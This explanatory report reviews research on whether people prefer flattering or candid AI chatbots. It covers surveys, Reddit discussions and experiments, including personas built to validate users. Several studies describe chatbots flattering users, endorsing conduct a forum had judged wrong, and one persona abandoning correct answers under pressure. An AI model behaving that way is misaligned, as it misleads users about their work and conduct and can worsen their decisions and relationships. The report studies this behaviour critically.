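None of these experiments sold candid criticism, because a rank or an average score doesn't identify a fault that someone can fix. The example below uses invented numbers and includes the benefit of fixing a fault.

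Suppose the lunch plan has a serious fault with probability *p*. Fixing the fault is worth *G* to the entrepreneur, hearing about it causes pain *h*, and praise gives pleasure *r*, all measured in dollars. The entrepreneur can consult an honest critic or a flatterer. Either one costs *c*, which might be a coach's fee or the value of the time spent reading a chatbot's reply.

The honest critic points out the fault if there is one and otherwise praises the plan. This is worth:

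*p*(*G* − *h*) + (1 − *p*)*r* − *c*

The flatterer always praises the plan. If the entrepreneur believes the praise, this is worth:

*r* − *c*

The honest critic's advantage is therefore:

*p*(*G* − *h* − *r*)

The honest critic is the better choice when fixing the fault is worth more than the hurt and the lost praise combined (*G* > *h* + *r*). The probability of a fault affects the size of the advantage but not which critic is better, because both give the same answer when the plan is sound.

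Let *p* be 0.4, *h* be $50 and *r* be $10. The table shows what each critic is worth in dollars, first at a price of $20 and then free.

| Gain from fixing the fault (*G*) | Honest critic at $20 | Flatterer at $20 | Honest critic, free | Flatterer, free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | −22 | −10 | −2 | 10 |
| 50 | −14 | −10 | 6 | 10 |
| 70 | −6 | −10 | 14 | 10 |
| 200 | 46 | −10 | 66 | 10 |

The honest critic is worth more to the entrepreneur than the flatterer when *G* is above $60. If each charges $20, the entrepreneur does best to hire the honest critic when *G* is above $85 and neither when it is below, because the flatterer's praise gives only $10 of pleasure. When both are free, the flatterer is the best choice if *G* is below $60. At a *G* of $30, the entrepreneur would pay up to $2 to avoid free honest criticism, much like the minority in the experiments.

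The calculation assumes that the honest critic always finds the fault and never invents one, that the entrepreneur always fixes it, and that a flattered entrepreneur never finds out about it. It also gives future gains the same weight as immediate hurt. Changing these assumptions can move the result a long way:

- **Weaker follow-through.** If the entrepreneur fixes the fault only half the time, *G* must be above $120 for honesty to beat flattery and above $170 for it to be worth $20. Giving future gains half weight has the same effect.
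- **A fault that comes out anyway.** If the entrepreneur will discover the fault after the launch, and the discovery will hurt just as much, flattery only postpones the pain. Honesty then wins whenever *G* is above $10.

Flattery also loses ground if the entrepreneur suspects it. Suppose praise from the flatterer gives no pleasure at all, while praise from the honest critic still gives $10. The flatterer is now worth −*c*, and the honest critic's advantage becomes:

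*p*(*G* − *h*) + (1 − *p*)*r*

The honest critic is then the better choice when *G* is above $35, down from $60. It is still worth $20 only when *G* is above $85, because distrusting the flatterer doesn't make honest criticism more useful or less painful.

But suspicion may not take away all the pleasure of praise. Golman and colleagues describe investors who, after the stock market had risen, logged in to their accounts several times over a weekend, when the market was closed. They seem to have enjoyed looking at good news they already knew. If suspected praise keeps half its value, honesty is the better choice when *G* is above $47.50.

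People may also value praise more from someone who rarely gives it. In *Intrinsic Information Preferences and Skewness*, most people preferred an adviser whose good news was rare but more informative than his bad news, and people were willing to pay for such news. But the University of Michigan's *OK, doc—just give it to me…skewed?* explains that people preferred their frequent bad news to be imprecise. Candid criticism is specific, so the honest critic in the illustration differs from that adviser.

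If the entrepreneur can't tell the honest critic from the flatterer and stops enjoying praise from either, the honest critic is worth less too. Honesty is still worth more than flattery when *G* is above $50, but the entrepreneur should now pay $20 for it only if fixing the fault is worth more than $100.

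## What do users say they want from AI, and does it match what they reward?

When researchers ask people what they want from AI, people tend to rank truth first. But researchers have seldom asked about criticism. When people rate actual answers, their ratings also depend heavily on features that nobody asked them about, such as length.

### What people ask for

Much of the evidence comes from PRISM, a public dataset collected in late 2023. Its 1,500 participants were English-speaking online workers from 75 countries, including samples matched to the census in Britain and the United States. They filled in a survey, then chatted with AI models and rated the replies.

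In one survey question, participants imagined instructing an AI how to behave and described, in two to five sentences, "what characteristics, personality traits or features you believe the AI should consistently exhibit". They could also say what they didn't want to see. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) sorted the answers by the values people expressed.

| What people asked for | Share of participants |
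|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 49% |
| Friendliness, kindness or support | 23% |
| Usefulness | 22% |
| Politeness | 22% |
| Protection from harm | 21% |
| Prudence, such as admitting uncertainty | 18% |
| Honesty | 9% |

Most people seem to have used "truthfulness" to mean getting facts right, since they chose words such as "factual" and "accurate". Others asked for reliable sources, every side of an argument, or knowledge even when it is unpopular. A chatbot that gave the lunch entrepreneur the correct sales tax rate would satisfy most of these people without judging the plan.

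A few came closer to asking for candid criticism. The 38 people who objected to guardrails on AI commonly wanted the truth even if "it hurts", though their examples were about censorship and political correctness. Other participants asked for something like the opposite, including one who wanted AI to "validate why I may feel certain ways".

These answers averaged 40 words, so people wrote whatever came to mind first. Someone who didn't mention truthfulness may have taken it for granted. Sorting the answers also took judgement, and two people who sorted them independently agreed only moderately.

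Surveys give very different figures on flattery depending on whether respondents are asked about it. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* describes interviews that the company's chatbot, Claude, held with 80,508 people in December 2025. Claude asked what they wanted from AI, then whether AI could develop in ways that went against their hopes or values. Without being asked about flattery, 10.8 per cent said they worried that AI was too agreeable or failed to push back, while 26.7 per cent worried about errors and unreliability. The participants were all Claude users who had volunteered, and Claude also classified their answers.

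*超七成受访者曾被AI“哄”得很舒服* (王, 2026) reports a *China Youth Daily* poll of 1,334 people in China, about 63 per cent of them born in 1990 or later. The pollsters asked whether AI had ever made them feel good by "coaxing" them, using a verb that can also mean to sweet-talk. Of the respondents, 27.1 per cent said this happened often and 47.7 per cent occasionally. AI had lavished praise on the work or ideas of 37.0 per cent and avoided negative comments.

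The pollsters also asked what might happen if AI went along with people for a long time. Of the respondents, 50.2 per cent said they would get distorted feedback and miss out on objective, useful advice, and 48.4 per cent said they might become conceited, but 32.0 per cent mentioned quick comfort when they were upset. Being asked about consequences probably helps explain why so many more people voiced concern than in Anthropic's interviews.

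Many respondents must have enjoyed flattery and also thought it harmful. In *'I find it sycophantic, but it gives me dopamine hits'*, Caddy (2026) finds the constant praise annoying but describes meeting people who love it. Some people evidently enjoy praise even when they know it is excessive.

### Complaints and praise on Reddit

People also talk about flattery when no researcher has asked. Noshin and colleagues searched a ChatGPT subreddit with 11.2 million members for 73 terms related to sycophancy. They collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments, written by 54,014 users in the second half of 2025. They read some of the discussions closely and used word lists to estimate how common each theme was.

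Serious concern about sycophancy appeared in about 9.5 per cent of the discussion, and positive views of it or related behaviour appeared in about 10.0 per cent. The comparison is rough because a word list isn't a reliable way to identify what a positive word refers to. The researchers also found the discussion by searching for flattery, so the figures don't show how many ChatGPT users are worried.

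The worried users described ChatGPT encouraging bad decisions and helping people justify cutting off their friends. One had been convinced that a project would succeed, then lost all motivation when they realised that ChatGPT's encouragement was flattery.

People who valued affirmation included those coping with trauma, isolation, low self-esteem or difficult relationships. One had suspected they were in an abusive relationship and credited ChatGPT with saving their life and their children's lives. Someone can want comfort in such circumstances and still want honest criticism of something else, such as a business plan.

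Some users checked for flattery by looking for stock openings such as "Perfect" and "Beautiful", while others reworded a question or put it to a rival chatbot to see whether the verdict changed. One user showed ChatGPT a hostile outburst, and it said the person responsible had lashed out. When the user claimed to be that person, ChatGPT praised them for being so collected.

About 8.0 per cent of the discussion was about custom prompts and instructions for reducing sycophancy. Users told ChatGPT to act as a rigorous instructor or a critical colleague, asked it "What am I overlooking?", or worded questions to hide the answer they hoped for. Others skipped the first paragraph of every reply, switched to another chatbot, or stopped discussing personal matters with AI.

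These workarounds take effort, so they are stronger evidence of what people want than survey answers. But many of the users only wanted the compliments to stop. One wanted ChatGPT to "just answer the damn question directly", which is a request for brevity. The user who asked what they were overlooking was much closer to seeking criticism.

Noshin and colleagues note that Reddit's users are younger, more Western and more comfortable with technology than people in general. The sample also leaves out everyone who uses ChatGPT without posting about it. That includes people who have never noticed the flattery, and probably many who like it and see no reason to discuss it.

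### What the same people rewarded

Researchers can use PRISM to compare what people said they wanted with how they rated replies. Chen and colleagues analysed importance ratings from 1,396 of its participants, who gave them on sliders from 0 to 100. Each item began "It is important that an AI language model" and ended with a phrase such as "produces factual and informative responses".

Each participant then had up to seven conversations, some on any subject and others about their values or a controversial topic. Up to four of the study's 21 models answered the opening message of each conversation, and the participant rated each answer from 1 to 100. This produced 29,347 rated responses for the analysis. After each conversation, participants said how well their top-rated answer had done on seven of the attributes and how much each attribute had mattered in choosing it.

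| Attribute | Importance in the survey | Importance in choosing an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful and relevant | 89.6 | 82.6 |
| Factual and informative | 88.7 | 79.4 |
| Well written and coherent | 86.8 | 82.6 |
| Safe | 80.5 | 72.1 |
| Covers several viewpoints | 76.0 | 66.0 |
| Creative and inspiring | 69.8 | 62.1 |
| Reflects my values or culture | 54.2 | 67.0 |

Values was the only attribute that scored higher as a reason for choosing an answer than it had in the survey. This could mean that people want more agreement than they admit. But participants could mark an attribute as not applicable, and in conversations on any subject they did so for values 21 per cent of the time. The score of 67.0 therefore leaves out many conversations in which values were irrelevant.

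Chen and colleagues next used software to measure twelve features of each answer's text and looked at which ones went with high ratings. Seven were stand-ins for the attributes in the survey. For factuality, for example, the software counted numbers and capitalised words, ignoring capitals at the start of a sentence. The other five, including length, formatting and refusals, had no counterpart in the survey.

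An answer one standard deviation longer scored 5.56 points higher than another answer to the same message, with the model and the other features held constant. Relevance to the message raised the score by 3.69 points and lists and headings raised it by 1.93, while language typical of refusals and AI disclaimers lowered it by 2.14. Cautions and caveats made almost no difference. Together, the five unasked features explained at least as much of the variation in ratings as the seven stand-ins did.

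The researchers then tested whether people rewarded the attributes they had called important. If they did, someone who ranked factuality unusually high should have given more weight to the factuality stand-in. For each standard deviation of extra importance, the weight on the matching stand-in rose by an average of 0.09 rating points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

But the result changed when the researchers replaced the text measures with other participants' average ratings of how factual, creative or safe each model was. With these averages, the weight rose by 0.85 points. People who cared more about factuality did tend to give higher ratings to models that others considered factual.

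People rewarded the particular attribute they cared about, though only by a small amount on a 100-point scale. To check whether good models had simply impressed everyone on everything, the researchers paired each priority with the models' reputation for a different attribute, and the average effect fell to about zero. These reputations reflect other people's impressions, which don't prove accuracy because a model can seem factual and be wrong.

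Participants whose written comments in earlier conversations asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in later ones, and those who had asked for longer answers gave it more. Their relative priorities on the sliders didn't predict this. Asking the lunch entrepreneur a specific question, such as "Should I list the faults first?", might therefore reveal more about their wishes than asking whether honesty matters, but nobody tested that here.

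Knowing people's stated wishes or personal information barely helped predict their individual choices. A general model without their stated wishes picked the higher-rated of two answers 65.8 per cent of the time. Adding the slider scores produced no detectable improvement, and the most useful personal information added only 0.13 percentage points. PRISM-X, a later experiment with 530 of the same people, also found little gain from tailoring AI to individuals.

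### Why words and ratings differ

One explanation is that people don't know what drives their own ratings. Participants' reasons for choosing an answer closely matched their impressions of it but had little to do with its measurable features. They also tended to see longer answers as more factual and informative, so someone who says "I chose it because it was informative" may be describing their impression accurately without realising that the answer's length helped create it.

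Another explanation is that the text measures were poor. The factuality measure gave higher scores to text with more numbers and capital letters, even if the text was false, and its scores had almost no relationship with how factual participants found an answer. The better match with other people's impressions supports this explanation, but some of the improvement may come from averaging many people's opinions, which reduces random error.

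What people want also depends on the situation. Response length mattered more to participants when they wrote longer messages or discussed controversial topics, and they penalized refusals less in controversial conversations. A slider can't capture these differences. For example, the entrepreneur might want every figure checked while drawing up the budget, but a little encouragement on the morning of the launch.

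All three explanations could be partly right, and people may also not notice when an answer is inaccurate. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked a random sample of 50 PRISM conversations and found 12 answers that made factual claims, nine of which contained at least one error. In two cases, the user had picked the option with the most mistakes. That is too few to say how often this happens, but it shows that someone who wants the truth can still reward an error. If the entrepreneur asks for accuracy but prefers a long, confident review with the wrong tax rate, they may not have spotted the mistake.

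A gap between what people say they want and how they rate answers doesn't by itself show that they are insincere about wanting honesty. Naveed and Fain contrast the popularity of truthfulness in PRISM with the low marks for respect and satisfaction that their own participants gave an accuracy-first chatbot. But the two groups were different people, so nobody necessarily contradicted themselves.

PRISM is also a poor guide to whether people want criticism. Its sliders measured the importance of factuality, but none of the seven attributes concerned disagreement or criticism of the user's work. The conversations date from late 2023 and used models that are now outdated. Half of the answers had 57 words or fewer, which leaves little room to explain what is wrong with a business plan.

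## After trying both, do users choose an AI that agrees or one that challenges them?

PRISM's participants rated chatbots that weren't set up to be especially agreeable or critical. More recently, several research teams have built both kinds and compared how people respond. People have usually responded better to the agreeable chatbot, but mostly when the alternative was a chatbot that opposed them. When Naveed and Fain compared an agreeable chatbot with an ordinary one, they detected no advantage.

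Most of these experiments also gave each participant only one chatbot. The researchers compared ratings from different people, so most participants never got to try both kinds and choose one.

### Choosing between three chatbots

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues asked 500 Americans to describe a personal situation on which they wanted advice. Each participant then had a brief conversation about it with each of three chatbots. One agreed with the participant, one set out several perspectives without taking a side, and one questioned the participant's views. The chatbots were called Model A, Model B and Model C, so participants couldn't tell them apart by name, and their order was random.

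Of the 500 participants, 273 (54.6 per cent) picked the agreeable model as the one they would most want to keep talking to. About a third would have picked it if people had no preference. The topic and the order of the conversations made no detectable difference. The margin of error is about four percentage points either way, so the majority is narrow.

The other 227 people split fairly evenly between the other two chatbots, 125 to 102. These counts are inferred from the paper's chi-squared statistic of 103.35, which measures how far the three totals depart from an even split. No other division of the 227 people produces that figure. The statistic doesn't show which chatbot came second, so either 20.4 or 25.0 per cent of participants chose the one that challenged them.

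People's reasons depended on which chatbot they had chosen:

- **The agreeable chatbot.** These people were more likely than either of the other groups to say that it understood them best. They were also more likely than those who chose the challenging chatbot to say that theirs was the easiest to talk to.
- **The challenging chatbot.** These people were more likely than those who chose the agreeable chatbot to say that theirs gave the most objective advice.
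- **The neutral chatbot.** These people mentioned being understood less often than those who chose the agreeable chatbot.

The three groups were about equally likely to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. Most people who picked the agreeable chatbot seem to have done so because they wanted a different kind of conversation, not because they thought its advice was better.

All three chatbots ran on GPT-4o, which tends to agree with users, so a second AI step removed validating language from the neutral chatbot's replies. The experiment shows that people prefer a chatbot that actively agrees with them to one that is deliberately neutral or one that challenges them. It doesn't show how they would compare any of the three with the ordinary chatbot they normally use.

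### What people want from AI and what they want from friends

Ibrahim and colleagues also asked 228 other people how important various kinds of support would be when they discussed a personal problem. Some rated support from someone close to them, and others rated support from an AI. In a separate experiment, 391 people discussed a problem with either the agreeable or the neutral chatbot and rated how much support they got. The table gives the differences between the groups in each study as effect sizes (*d*).

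| Kind of support | Wanted more from a close person than from AI | Received more from the agreeable AI than from the neutral one |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional: understanding and care | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Esteem: validation and recognition of strengths | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Certainty: confidence and clear next steps | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| Information: practical advice and new perspectives | No detectable difference | No detectable difference |

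The agreeable chatbot gave people more of what they mainly look for in friends and family, but no more of the practical advice they want equally from AI and from friends and family. This resembles the gap between stated and revealed preferences in PRISM, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Participants rated emotional support as less important from an AI than from a friend, but they may still have wanted some from an AI. The stated preferences and the chatbot ratings also came from different people.

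### Three weeks of agreement

To find out whether people tire of a flattering chatbot, Ibrahim and colleagues followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks. They randomly assigned participants to the agreeable, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to a comparison group with no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters. The researchers chose topics on which agreement could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

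People did not tire of the agreeable chatbot. Its users felt more understood than users of the neutral and challenging chatbots did. They also found the conversations more helpful, felt better afterwards and were more inclined to act on the advice. Of these ratings, only feeling understood rose over the three weeks, and it rose faster with the agreeable chatbot than with the neutral one. The chatbots had no memory of earlier conversations, so the increase didn't come from their retaining information about the user.

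Each week, participants also rated how inclined they were to seek personal advice from their chatbot and from friends and family. They preferred friends and family, but that preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale with the agreeable chatbot than with the neutral one (*d* = 0.19). Feeling understood by the chatbot statistically accounted for 59 per cent of that difference.

Users of the agreeable chatbot gained little else. Their emotional well-being was no better than with the neutral or challenging chatbot. They were slightly less satisfied with their social lives than users of the neutral chatbot (5.51 versus 5.70 out of 7), although they spent about as much time with others. Participants rated each conversation without knowing how the three weeks would turn out, and someone who knew might choose differently.

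### Agreement or disapproval after a quarrel

The best-known evidence that people prefer sycophancy comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026). In three experiments with 2,405 Americans, an AI either endorsed or disapproved of what someone had done in a conflict.

In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The forum's users had decided that the poster was in the wrong, but GPT-4o had sided with the poster. Each participant read one reply that either endorsed the behaviour or agreed with the forum. In the other experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot over eight turns.

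The agreeable AI did better every time. In the live conversations, participants rated its answers 0.46 points higher for quality on a seven-point scale. They also trusted its competence (0.43 points) and integrity (0.45 points) more. The differences were larger on every measure in the imagined disputes.

Participants in the live conversations also said they would be more likely to return to the agreeable chatbot with similar questions. Cheng and colleagues found that the average rating for the agreeable chatbot was 13 per cent higher, or 0.61 points on a seven-point scale. They did not measure whether anyone came back. These figures imply that the disapproving chatbot averaged about 4.7, which is above the midpoint, so many participants would have been willing to use it again.

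One possible explanation is that the disapproving AI sounded colder. To test this, the researchers wrote the replies for 804 of the participants in two styles, one warm and human-like and the other neutral and machine-like. Style had no detectable effect on ratings of quality or willingness to return, or on how much agreement affected either one. The warm style did narrow the agreeable AI's lead in trust in its integrity by an estimated 0.57 points, but that estimate is imprecise and the true figure could be close to zero.

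The test makes it unlikely that friendliness alone explains the preference. But tact is different from warmth, and the experiment didn't compare blunt with gentle disapproval.

In another version, with 801 participants, the researchers attributed the same AI-written replies to either a person or an AI. Participants again rated agreeable replies higher. They were more willing, by 0.67 points, to return to the adviser when they believed it was human. People may therefore like agreement for reasons that have little to do with AI, which fits the evidence that employees drop colleagues who contradict their view of themselves.

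These results show a rejection of candid criticism only to the extent that the criticism was deserved. In the imagined disputes it probably was, since the forum's users had reached the same verdict. The live conversations are harder to judge because Cheng, Lee and colleagues deliberately asked about ambiguous and fairly minor conflicts, as they explained in an earlier version of the paper (2025). Some participants who rated the disapproving chatbot lower may have been objecting to unfair criticism.

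The agreeable AI's advice had a drawback that the ratings didn't reflect. After the live conversations, people who had used it rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and half a point less willing to make amends. When participants in the imagined disputes wrote to the other person, 75 per cent of those who had read a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had read an agreeable one.

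### Politics

People also prefer agreement when they talk about politics. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) found across three experiments with 3,285 people that they preferred chatbots that validated their views to ones that challenged them, and also chose to interact with the validating ones.

*Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment in which 1,083 Americans discussed gun control with GPT-4o, and another in which 1,019 discussed abortion, immigration or universal healthcare with GPT-5. Both included a chatbot with no special instructions, and the gun-control experiment had a comparison group that talked to a chatbot about cats and dogs.

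The remaining experiment, with 1,183 people and models from three companies, separated the effects of validation and argument. Some chatbots supplied facts for or against the participant's position, while others agreed or disagreed without supplying any. Validation made conversations enjoyable, while one-sided facts made people's opinions more extreme. A chatbot could therefore give people much of the pleasure of agreement while presenting facts on both sides, although the experiment didn't test that combination.

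Iyer (2025) reports in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* that talking to the agreeable chatbot about gun control made opinions 2.68 percentage points more extreme, while talking to the disagreeable one made them 2.28 points less extreme. The researchers had expected the ordinary chatbot, GPT-4o without instructions, to make opinions more extreme as well, but they found no significant increase on this topic.

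### Do people know they are choosing flattery?

Someone who prefers a flattering answer may believe it is honest. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments rated agreeable and disapproving AI as objective at the same rate, according to Stanford University (2026). Participants often described the agreeable AI as "fair" or "honest". One likely reason for the equal ratings is that the AI supported users in neutral, academic-sounding language and rarely told them outright that they were "right".

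In the political experiments, Rathje and colleagues found that participants saw the validating chatbots as unbiased and the challenging ones as highly biased. Both kinds had instructions to take a side, so a careful observer should have suspected both of bias.

People may judge chatbots better after trying several side by side. In Ibrahim and colleagues' choice experiment, those who picked the challenging chatbot were more likely to say they chose it for its objective advice. But they were explaining a choice they had just made, and perhaps a fifth to a quarter of people already value being challenged.

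As with the factual errors in PRISM, people who choose flattery without recognising it haven't shown that they prefer it to the truth. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest testing whether warnings or labels would change people's choices, since participants in their experiment had neither.

### Agreement against an ordinary chatbot

Naveed and Fain tested what happens when the alternative to a flatterer isn't an opponent. They gave GPT-5.4-mini, an OpenAI model, four sets of instructions, which they call personas:

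- **Objective.** It judged claims on their merits, as described earlier.
- **Baseline.** It had no added instructions.
- **Soft-sycophantic.** It led with agreement and raised any concerns gently.
- **Hard-sycophantic.** It never told users they were wrong, even about facts.

They then randomly assigned 200 Americans to one persona each. Participants discussed whether social media companies should moderate content more strictly, whether a four-day working week should become standard, and whether governments should ban single-use plastics.

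After each conversation, participants rated on a five-point scale how respectfully the chatbot had treated their viewpoint and how satisfied they were. The table shows how much higher the other personas scored than the objective one, adjusted for topic and participants' initial views. It also shows how the personas behaved in two automated tests without participants. One measured how often replies validated the user, and the other how often the model still gave a correct answer after a simulated user had repeatedly argued for a different one.

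| Persona | Replies that validated the user | Correct answers after pressure | Respect, compared with objective | Satisfaction, compared with objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 50% | 82% | – | – |
| Baseline | 78% | 60% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Soft-sycophantic | 94% | 45% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Hard-sycophantic | 94% | 9% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

People clearly liked the objective persona least and trusted it 0.52 points less than the baseline. But its average scores were 3.66 for respect and 3.76 for satisfaction, so most people didn't find it insulting or useless.

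Neither sycophantic persona scored significantly higher than the baseline on respect, satisfaction or trust, even though the hard-sycophantic one abandoned nearly all its correct answers under pressure. Participants may never have seen it do this, because they were discussing matters of opinion.

Naveed and Fain's explanation is that the baseline was already so agreeable that people had little more to gain. In another automated test, they compared the model's feedback on a piece of work with and without a statement that the user really liked the work. When the feedback differed in positivity, the baseline was more positive with the statement 94.7 per cent of the time, and even the objective persona was more positive with it 65.2 per cent of the time.

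The rating scale may also have hidden a difference, since the baseline's average satisfaction score of 4.41 out of five left little room for improvement. With only about 50 people per persona, the experiment could easily have missed a small advantage.

The experiment also can't separate honesty from manner. The objective persona was told to avoid needless harshness, but also to skip unnecessary praise, be brief and point out flaws nobody had asked about. The sycophantic personas were told to be warm. Participants may have disliked disagreement, a curt manner or both, and Naveed and Fain say they can't tell which.

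The objective persona may also have unsettled people. Participants changed their opinions about equally often with all four personas, in roughly 37 per cent of discussions. But their confidence in their opinions fell in 13.9 per cent of discussions with the objective persona, compared with 3.6 per cent with the baseline. Losing confidence in a poorly supported opinion is often good, though it may not feel good at the time.

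### Feedback on people's own writing

Naveed and Fain's other experiment comes closest to the lunch entrepreneur's situation, because participants had produced something for the chatbot to criticise. In it, 198 Americans each wrote two emails, one to a shop that had sent the wrong headphones and one to a property manager about noisy neighbours. They wrote a first draft alone, got at least two rounds of feedback from one of the four personas, and revised the draft themselves.

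People who used the objective persona added about 15 words to each email, compared with seven for the soft-sycophantic persona and nine for each of the others. Only the difference between the objective and soft-sycophantic personas was statistically significant. An AI grader then scored the drafts from zero to five without knowing which persona had given the feedback.

Emails improved by 0.34 points with the objective persona, 0.29 with the baseline, 0.32 with the soft-sycophantic persona and 0.24 with the hard-sycophantic one. After adjustment for the quality of the first drafts, no persona's final scores differed from the baseline persona's by more than 0.04 points, a difference easily explained by chance. The results rule out a large benefit from objective feedback on these emails, but a small benefit remains possible.

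The task left little room for honest criticism to be useful. Nearly two-thirds of participants rated their English as advanced, and a complaint about headphones has few flaws that its writer would miss. All four personas also had instructions to point out problems with clarity, grammar and completeness, so even the flattering ones had some criticism to offer. A harder test would use work with a serious flaw that the writer might overlook, such as a business plan that leaves wages out of its budget.

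Naveed and Fain report how people revised their emails but not how much they liked the feedback. The low ratings for the objective persona come entirely from the policy discussions, so they don't show how people feel about candid criticism of their own work. One small clue is that participants had about three exchanges per email whichever persona they used, so those who got objective feedback didn't stop asking for it any sooner.

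### What was the agreeable chatbot competing with?

| Experiment | Domain | Agreeable AI compared with | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, live conversations (800 people) | Participants' own conflicts | Disapproving AI | Quality rating and intention to return | Agreeable AI higher by 0.46 and 0.61 points out of seven |
| Ibrahim and colleagues, choice (500) | Personal advice | Neutral and challenging AI | Which one people would keep talking to | 54.6% chose the agreeable AI |
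| Ibrahim and colleagues, three weeks (1,364) | Personal advice | Neutral and challenging AI, or none | Ratings after each conversation | People felt most understood by the agreeable AI |
| Rathje and colleagues (3,285) | Politics | Disagreeable AI | Preference and choice | People preferred and chose the agreeable AI |
| Naveed and Fain, discussions (200) | Public policy | Objective and ordinary AI | Respect, satisfaction and trust | Objective AI lower; no detectable gain over ordinary AI |
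| Naveed and Fain, emails (198) | Participants' own writing | Objective and ordinary AI | Quality of the final email | No detectable difference |

The claim that "users prefer sycophancy" can mean that they would choose a flattering chatbot over a critical one, or that they want more flattery than chatbots already give them. The experiments provide good evidence for the first but very little for the second.

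Even Cheng and colleagues' results fit this reading. They set up their agreeable chatbot to endorse users' actions about as often as leading commercial products do, which is often. Across 11 models, the AI took the user's side in 51 per cent of the Reddit disputes in which the forum had found the user at fault. In effect, the live conversations compared an AI about as agreeable as the usual products with one that disapproved, and people preferred the kind they were used to.

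Rathje and colleagues' disagreeable chatbots, like Ibrahim and colleagues' challenging one, questioned people's views by design, so people who rejected them weren't necessarily rejecting honest criticism. Cheng and colleagues' replies to the imagined disputes and Naveed and Fain's objective persona offered fairer criticism, but people gave them lower ratings too. Unfair opposition therefore probably doesn't explain the whole preference for agreement, at least when the subject is someone's conduct or opinions.

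The choice of comparison may also affect how harmful agreement appears. Cheng and colleagues found that people were less willing to repair a relationship after talking to an agreeable AI than after talking to a disapproving one. Ibrahim and colleagues compared an agreeable AI with a neutral one in a further 1,099-person experiment on conflicts, and found no increase in blame towards the other person and no loss of perspective-taking. The two studies measured different things, so their results don't contradict each other, but part of the difference in Cheng and colleagues' experiments may come from the disapproving AI making people more contrite.

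### Ratings, intentions and behaviour

Most of these results are ratings or stated intentions given after a short conversation by participants who, unlike Conlon and Schwardmann's, had no incentive to choose truthfully.

Where researchers recorded behaviour, the differences were smaller than the ratings suggest. In Naveed and Fain's policy discussions, people exchanged an average of 3.57 messages and replies with the objective persona and 3.28 with the hard-sycophantic one, a difference that could be due to chance. In the three-week experiment, people were about as likely to drop out whether their chatbot agreed with them, stayed neutral or challenged them, and 84 per cent of participants completed all 12 conversations. But they earned about $12 an hour, plus a $10 bonus for finishing, and few users of a real product are paid to talk to a chatbot that challenges them.

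## Do users want more flattery than they already get, and will companies supply it?

Naveed and Fain's experiment was too small to rule out a slight preference for a flattering chatbot over an ordinary one. Conlon and Schwardmann ran a much larger test in March 2026, with 1,510 Americans and about 10,000 conversations. Their participants liked extra flattery slightly less than the usual amount. Companies may supply more flattery anyway, because training a model on people's choices can make it more flattering even if people chose the answers for other reasons.

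### Thirty decisions and two chatbots

Each participant faced ten decisions from a set of 30 that economists often study. They had to decide, for example, how to split $1,000 between a savings account and a stock fund, how much of $3 to share with a stranger, and how much tax someone owed on an income of $50,000. They first said which way they were leaning, such as towards sharing a lot or a little. Then, at random, they got one of three treatments:

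- **No chat.** They went straight to the decision.
- **Baseline.** They talked for about three minutes to a chatbot that imitated the style of products such as ChatGPT.
- **More sycophantic.** They talked to the same chatbot with an extra instruction to help them "feel confident in the way they're leaning".

Every participant got each treatment at least three times. Half of the chats used GPT-4o and half used the newer GPT-5.2.

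Both chatbots favoured the user's side. Of the arguments the baseline chatbot raised, 62 per cent supported the participant's leaning, and the extra instruction increased that to 77 per cent. Research assistants read 160 of the conversations and rated the chatbots on nine-point scales. They gave the baseline 5.8 for agreement and 5.4 for flattery, and the more sycophantic version about 7.0 and 6.1. A flattery score of 5 meant neither flattering nor critical, so they rated even the more sycophantic version as only mildly flattering.

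One participant leaned towards signing up for a lot of dull counting jobs at 25 cents each. The baseline chatbot mentioned the extra money but warned that repetitive work can drag, and the participant signed up for 10 of a possible 20 jobs. Another participant leaned towards doing only a few. The more sycophantic chatbot called this sensible and agreed that tedious tasks are draining, but didn't mention the money the participant would miss out on.

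### Would people have the same chatbot back?

After each conversation, participants rated how useful and enjoyable it was, on scales from 1 to 5. They then chose between the same chatbot and a different one for a later conversation. To encourage honest answers, the researchers carried out one of these choices for a random 1 per cent of participants.

Participants had just used one chatbot and couldn't identify the alternative, so those who asked for a different one may have been curious as well as dissatisfied. But that applies to both versions, so random assignment still makes the comparison between them fair.

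The table shows how the extra instruction and the newer model each changed people's answers.

| Outcome | More sycophantic instead of baseline | GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness, out of 5 | −0.07 | +0.18 |
| Enjoyment, out of 5 | −0.03 | +0.12 |
| Wanting the same chatbot again | −1.5 percentage points | +5.6 percentage points |

Participants wanted the same chatbot again 65 per cent of the time. The 1.5-point drop with extra flattery is only weak evidence that it put them off, because chance alone would produce a gap at least that large between 5 and 10 per cent of the time if the flattery made no difference. The plausible range runs from a fall of about three points to almost no change, so extra flattery is unlikely to have raised demand substantially. There is stronger evidence that it made the chatbot less useful.

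The newer model raised repeat demand by nearly four times as much as extra sycophancy lowered it. On these figures, a company that wants users to return would do better to improve its model than to make it more flattering.

Before each of their first nine decisions, participants also said whether they would rather talk to an AI about that decision or a later one. They were more likely to want AI for decisions that had a correct answer or were complex, and less likely to want it for moral ones. They also tended to find conversations more useful and enjoyable when they had asked for them. This suggests they wanted help more than reassurance, although the question only compared one decision with another.

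### Is today's level the one people like best?

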